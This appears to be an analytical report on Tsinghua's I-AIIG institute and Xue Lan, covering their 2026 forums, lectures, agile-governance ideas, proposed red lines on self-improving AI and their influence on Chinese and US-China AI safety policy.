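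The framework is a way to assess what an agent can do, classify the threats that follow and choose policy responses. This order makes sense because an agent that can only search a library catalogue needs fewer limits than one that can move money or run commands on other computers. The hard part is deciding which abilities should trigger which limits, but I-AIIG's summary has no thresholds or examples. It also doesn't mention any company or ministry that has agreed to use the framework.

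The WAIC chair's statement, which Jiemian published, also addresses the subject. It says that agents must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and warns that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.

IAGA and China Merchants, a state-owned group with a vehicle-testing business, also launched a scheme to test and rate the safety of AI in cars. It covers driving, the cockpit, vehicle control and the cloud services behind them. This may be the launch most likely to affect a product soon, because rating a car's software is a narrower task than governing agents in general.

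### The closed-door dialogue

The more technical discussion took place that evening at a different venue and was closed to the public. CnAISDA organised the dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, and I-AIIG was one of four co-hosts. More than 70 people attended, including embassy officials and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

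Yao opened it with a shorter list of risks than in 2024: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". I-AIIG doesn't define the last two. Long-horizon loss of control probably refers to AI drifting away from human control over long tasks, and cognitive erosion to people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. Yao argued that safety can't come from isolation and that trust requires open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

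Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability, the theme of the morning's index. The safety presentations came from other institutions. Xu Wei of Tsinghua's computer science institute covered safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for safety capability. Such models normally sort organisations into levels by how developed their safety practices are.

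The group then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. If they did, a developer might not have to repeat every test in every country, but each government would have to trust tests it did not run. I-AIIG's report has no conclusions on this and names no foreign participant.

### Geneva, July 2026

I-AIIG had already joined Globethics and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in organising a 2025 meeting in Geneva on preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable*. MPAI (2025) reports that members of the institute also helped two Swiss universities and a standards group with an invitation-only workshop on global AI governance on 10 July that year.

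On 6 July 2026, the opening day of the UN Global Dialogue, the institute and the Simon Institute held a larger and more prominent event with 18 partner organisations. Nearly 200 people attended. The speakers included Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate and co-chair of the UN scientific panel; Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy; Shen Jian, a Chinese ambassador in Geneva; Stephen Clare, lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety; and Russell.

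Xue argued that excluding researchers because of their nationality goes against the values of science and harms everyone. He proposed "safe zones" where scientists from rival countries could work together on problems such as AI safety, and asked national safety institutes to cooperate more closely. I-AIIG (2026) reports that he also wanted more money for research partnerships and exchanges, especially with developing countries.

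Deciding which work belongs in a safe zone is difficult. Research on how to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon can reveal how to get that help. Better methods for making models follow instructions also make them more useful to companies and armies. Work such as shared definitions or accident-reporting procedures carries much less of this risk and would be easier to start with. I-AIIG doesn't say in its account which projects Xue had in mind.

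Russell wanted innovation to stay within a "safe envelope" of internationally agreed limits on how AI behaves. Similarly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities in his message to the Dialogue itself, according to IISD.

Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai AI research institute and sits on the UN panel, said scientists need more access to frontier systems, computing power and practical evidence from industry. Such access also matters for Russell's point, because limits on behaviour mean little unless someone outside the company can check whether a model stays within them. Companies and governments may refuse that access to foreigners.

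The speakers agreed that the science of AI risk had advanced and that more cooperation was needed. I-AIIG reports no joint statement, funding or new project. The speakers treated the next Global Dialogue, in 2027, as the next occasion for progress.

### New York and Beijing

Much less is known about the session in New York on 23 September 2026, "Governing AI in the Real World: From Frontier Innovation to Global Action". ITU's *Affiliate Sessions* lists it as a two-hour hybrid meeting at UNU's policy research centre, organised by I-AIIG, IASEAI and three UNU bodies. I-AIIG says on its home page that experts discussed practical approaches to governance. Neither source names a speaker or reports a result.

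I-AIIG calls it an "official" affiliate session. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes these sessions as independently organised and lists dozens, from youth workshops to company receptions. The label shows that the session was on the UN week's programme, not that governments negotiated anything there.

The institute also works with UN agencies in Beijing. On 5 January 2026, it and UNDP China held a policy dialogue on AI and development at the UN building, with sessions on topics including legislation and governance, according to HKUST MIRC, a media research centre in Hong Kong.

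### The lectures

In the tenth online lecture, on 18 June 2026, human rights scholar Susan Perry and computer scientist Claudia Roda spoke about recorded testimonies from victims and witnesses of mass violence. Archives such as the USC Shoah Foundation's oral histories serve historians and teachers, and support efforts to establish justice after atrocities.

They said three changes have made these archives easier to use and to attack. Analogue recordings have become digital, files have moved from local storage to the cloud, and AI is taking over work from human curators. Someone can now break into an archive and alter a file, or clone a survivor's voice and invent a testimony.

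The worst damage from forgery may be to the credibility of genuine recordings. Once people know that convincing fakes are common, a perpetrator or denier can dismiss real evidence as fake without having to forge anything, an effect known as the "liar's dividend".

Perry and Roda then described a gap in international law. Human rights law mainly protects the living, but many of the witnesses are dead. The law of armed conflict covers human remains and archives, but only in particular wartime settings. Neither establishes who must look after digital testimony for decades. According to I-AIIG, they proposed extending the principle of dignity to digital space, much as the law already protects the bodies of the dead. They also drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics for a preliminary framework covering security, privacy, accountability and other principles.

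The comparison with human remains gives a moral reason to protect a recording after the speaker's death, but it is less helpful on how to do so. Unlike a body, a recording can exist in thousands of copies, and a forger can change one without touching the original, so protection depends on proving which copy is authentic. The aims of protection may also conflict, because wide access to the originals helps the public spot fakes, while respect for the victims may require limits on access. An audience member raised this conflict between openness and privacy. I-AIIG says the speakers answered with specific cases but doesn't say what they were.

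Perry and Roda spoke as winners of the Beruniy Prize, which UNESCO awarded for the first time in November 2025, in Samarkand. The Government of Uzbekistan's *The laureates of the UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy International Prize were announced in Samarkand* (2025) lists the winners as Perry and Roda; the Brazilian professor Virgílio Almeida; and Xue, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian of I-AIIG. Tsinghua University says the third award went to the institute itself.

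On 5 August 2026, Almeida and Liang led lectures and discussions on AI ethics for more than 300 competitors, presumably from the youth innovation contest that I-AIIG supports. Almeida is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, according to TWAS's *Brazilian Virgílio Almeida receives UNESCO-Uzbekistan AI Ethics Prize*. I-AIIG's notice doesn't number the event, so it's unclear whether it counts as the eleventh lecture.

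Outside the numbered series, Liang also spoke at an online conference with a Barcelona institute on 17 April. He said open-source AI can spread innovation more widely but requires stronger governance, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026).

There seems to be no public list of the first nine lectures, so it is unclear from public sources how many of the ten deal with AI safety. The tenth does if AI safety includes deepfakes and attacks on archives. As I-AIIG describes them, neither the tenth lecture nor the August event was about losing control of advanced AI.

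## How much weight do Xue Lan and the institute carry in China and abroad?

Xue Lan has more influence than the institute he leads, and probably more in China than abroad. He chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which has written principles for companies and officials to follow. Foreign politicians and UN bodies also listen to him, but it is hard to trace any of their decisions to him.

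### Agile governance

Xue's argument starts with the speed of AI development. In Kuo's *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he says AI is unlike other new technologies because new frontier models can now appear within weeks of each other and because AI affects nearly every part of life. Regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, draft a comprehensive rule, consult experts and take the draft through due process. By the time they finish, the technology has changed, which scholars call the "pacing problem".

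His response is agile governance. In I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he says regulators should act quickly instead of always trying to be accurate and comprehensive, even if the first rules have gaps, because "you can update later anyway". He also says they should prefer a nudge to a heavy punishment, except where there is "clear danger to public interests".

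He also wants government and companies to look for risks together instead of playing cat and mouse, presumably because a regulator who has to catch companies out will learn about new problems late. In Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), Xue gives the example of Samsung, Intel and other rival chipmakers, which did basic research together in the 1990s and then competed on products. But that research could help all the chipmakers sell more, whereas a safety measure may delay a launch and help a less careful rival. Chinese companies' unfulfilled Seoul commitments also suggest that goodwill may not be enough.

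21st Century Business Herald titled its November 2026 interview with Xue Lan "AI governance is a global public good". A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, so countries tend to spend too little on it. In an October article, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), Xue says the world is short of shared safety tests, compatible standards and joint research. Countries test frontier models in different ways and can't easily compare results. He calls this shortage a matter of survival, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software security holes on a large scale by themselves.

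Catastrophic risk is only part of Xue Lan's work. In a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he compared today's AI models to early car engines, which changed society only after governments and businesses had created roads, petrol stations, insurance and traffic laws. He said the central task of AI's next stage is to build the equivalent systems, including safety audits and certification as well as computing power, energy, data and public education.

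### Can quick rules handle irreversible harm?

Agile governance relies on officials being able to fix a rule after it fails. They can do this if some people are hurt because a deepfake rule has a gap, but if people permanently lose control of an AI system, there may be nobody in a position to fix anything.

Xue has an answer, though not a detailed one. In a People's Daily interview from July 2026, translated by Pekingnology, he names misuse, loss of control and wider social disruption as the main kinds of risk, and calls loss of control the most concerning. He says preparation has to come first because past experience is no guide to new problems. He also says AI could start improving itself continuously without human engineers, a stage that "must be avoided". A month later he suggested to Yicai that countries could set technical red lines, as they have for nuclear non-proliferation.

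So he seems to want revisable rules for most AI and a fixed limit for AI that improves itself. He may also want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist who has worked with him, said in April that the two of them and the American physicist Max Tegmark had joined a statement on stopping it.

It would be hard to tell when a company had crossed the red line. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but self-improvement would happen in software inside a company, where engineers might hand over their work to AI bit by bit. Xue told Yicai that AI differs from nuclear weapons, whose consequences people fully understand. That difference also makes it harder to know where to set the limit. He doesn't say in these interviews who would check compliance or what would happen to a country that broke the rule. When the People's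 Daily interviewer asked whether a pause in AI development could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but didn't say yes or no.

His exception for "clear danger" doesn't solve the problem either. It is about when to punish, and he told Senator Bernie Sanders that international efforts fall short partly because people may not see AI risks coming. According to Brookings, the UN scientific panel similarly warned in its first report that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

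Speed could still be an advantage. A government that acts on incomplete evidence is better prepared for a sudden danger than one that spends three years on a perfect law. But the first version of the rule would have to be strict, because officials can loosen a rule later and can't undo a catastrophe. Xue's preference for nudges conflicts with this, and so does the history he cites. He told Yicai he trusts in human reason because people eventually came together in the Second World War and created the United Nations, but tens of millions had died by then.

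### Influence on Chinese policy

China's Ministry of Science and Technology backs the committee Xue chairs, according to Fox News. Xue told Sanders that China began with the committee's governance principles, then passed basic laws on personal information, data and cybersecurity, and later added specific rules such as those for generative AI.

This is the best evidence that he has affected policy, but it is his own account, and he gets the order of events slightly wrong, since the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the committee published its principles. The committee also issued a set of ethical norms in 2021. In an interview on a Tsinghua site, Xue said the norms would give companies clear standards and government departments a useful guide. Neither document is a law. They show that the state asked Xue and his colleagues for advice, but not which clauses of later regulations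 came from them.

He may also have helped organize safety commitments by Chinese AI companies. In the transcript of the Sanders meeting, included in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue says that "we organized" a group of them to sign an updated set of commitments at the 2025 Shanghai conference. In its own version, the institute says only that leading companies signed. It isn't clear whether "we" meant the institute, the committee or China in general.

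Chinese AI rules look agile, in that ministries issue narrow measures and revise them, but that doesn't prove that Xue is the reason. Yao Xu of Fudan University also argues for small, fast legislative steps, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), and officials may have come to the same method through experience. Matt Sheehan's comparison of Chinese and American academics at the 2024 Shanghai forum is some evidence that Chinese scholars in general have influence, but he was the institute's guest and wasn't talking about Xue in particular.

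### Influence abroad

Xue has a long international record, but much of it consists of attending events. Yicai reports that in 2024 he was among the scholars who called in the journal *Science* for a "safety brake" on AI. His signature put him in public agreement with foreign scientists on extreme risks, but its effect on governments is much harder to establish.

In March 2026, Xue spoke at a UN consultation ahead of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026), he said that managing risk and promoting development reinforce each other, and he asked for national rules that work together. He was one of many contributors. Brookings reports that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups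 ranked safety first, and Xue's position addressed both concerns.

He has also taken part in a China-US Track II dialogue, in which scholars, former officials and business people meet alongside official diplomacy. Its third meeting took place by video on 28 February 2025. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs led the Chinese side, which included Xue, Zeng, a Baidu executive and a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet. Craig Mundie and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, led the American side. According to *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*, the two sides agreed that AI governance was important and that they should keep talking.

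The private talks produced few public results, but Mundie and Cui Tiankai both took part, five months before their conversation on stage at the institute's Shanghai forum. That conversation was therefore more like a public continuation of the earlier talks.

### The Capitol Hill meeting

Xue's most prominent appearance in American politics was by video, at a public discussion on the existential risks of AI that Sanders held in Washington on the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). The discussion was livestreamed from the Capitol and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The other speakers were Tegmark, Zeng and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

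Xue said international efforts had been fragmented and "not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem and geopolitics. He proposed that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, and help poorer countries build their AI capacity. For the first of these he used the idea of "safe zones", which he later took to Geneva.

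He also asked Americans to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a US-China AI race, Axios reported in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He argued that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead. That is possible, but in July he told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States currently have the resources to develop the largest models. So the two-country race fairly describes the frontier for now, even if it is a bad guide to policy.

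Criticism began before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the Chinese guests, and Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

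By November, Bessent himself was announcing cooperation with China. He said the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed on the channel in September.

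This is close to what Xue and the institute had proposed. The institute co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in July 2025, and in his October article, Xue expected a system for sharing information about frontier risks to be the first priority of the official talks. But warning channels between nuclear powers are an old idea, and officials could easily have thought of one without him. The timing is also little evidence of his influence, since Axios was already reporting on 30 April that AI safety would probably be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in May.

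The meeting's effect on Congress is also hard to find. In September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He also planned a private briefing for senators that month, with Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Neither Xue nor Zeng was listed as a speaker. Responsible Statecraft, which was sympathetic to the April meeting, called Sanders the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on the risk, so Xue had reached a politician whose position was unusual in Washington.

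### Other Chinese bodies

The institute is one of several Chinese participants in international discussions of AI safety, and the same people often take part in more than one of them.

- **Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS)** approaches AI as a question of national security and relations between the great powers. Its May 2026 seminar on frontier risks and US-China cooperation included experts from the Chinese military's National Defense University, according to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026). I-AIIG's Xiao Qian moderated it.
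- **Concordia AI** is a specialist organisation outside the universities, and its work on frontier models is more technical than the institute's.
- **The China AI Safety and Development Association** is a network of institutions, so it has a better claim to speak for Chinese safety research as a whole.
- **The International Dialogues on AI Safety** bring together senior scientists from several countries, who draft and sign joint statements. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua founded them with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023.

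The scientists' dialogues are an international series with Chinese co-founders, and they produce more specific texts than the institute's forums. At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, participants warned that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Readers can check such a forecast and see who signed it. The institute's strength is that it brings UN agencies, diplomats, companies and development officials into the same programme, though this range makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

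### The case for doubt, and the reply

Critics in the United States focus on Xue's ties to the state, and they can point to his public statements. In the July interview he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said the Communist Party was particularly good at learning. In April he was a guest in a People's Daily series on studying Xi Jinping Thought. In his October article he accuses the leading technological power, clearly the United States, of using the language of governance to package a technology blockade, and says China has filled a gap in the supply of safety. He told Sanders that the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems" but didn't name any.

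In the same October article, Xue also sets out a fairly specific safety agenda. He wants the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to start with working groups on AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He asks governments to keep channels between scientists free of geopolitical interference. A Chinese scholar who wants officials to adopt such proposals has good reason to present them as part of official policy. Outsiders can't tell how much of the praise is sincere and how much is meant to get officials to listen.

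The influence of the institute's events is also open to doubt. Their hosts choose the speakers and write most of the reports, and nothing the participants agree on binds a government or a company. There are few outside assessments to compare with the institute's own.

Defenders can reply that closeness to the state makes these contacts useful. An independent critic in Beijing could speak more freely but might have no way to report to a minister. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former US officials make a related case for official AI safety talks, which they say give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Scholars with access to officials can offer some of the same insight, though they can also pass on a message their government wants foreigners to hear.

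The other defence is that informal channels stay open when official ones close. The Track II meeting of February 2025 came more than eighteen months before the governments' first dedicated AI safety talks of Trump's second term, which Pekingnology reported were due in mid-September 2026. Similar exchanges were continuing that month, while Washington was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models and Beijing was attacking US chip controls, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). R. David Edelman, an American participant, has seven years' experience of another such dialogue, according to Brookings' *From Geneva*. The institute is only one part of this network, and the dialogue Xue joined in 2025 would probably have continued without him. But such contacts matter most in a crisis, when it helps to know already whom to call.
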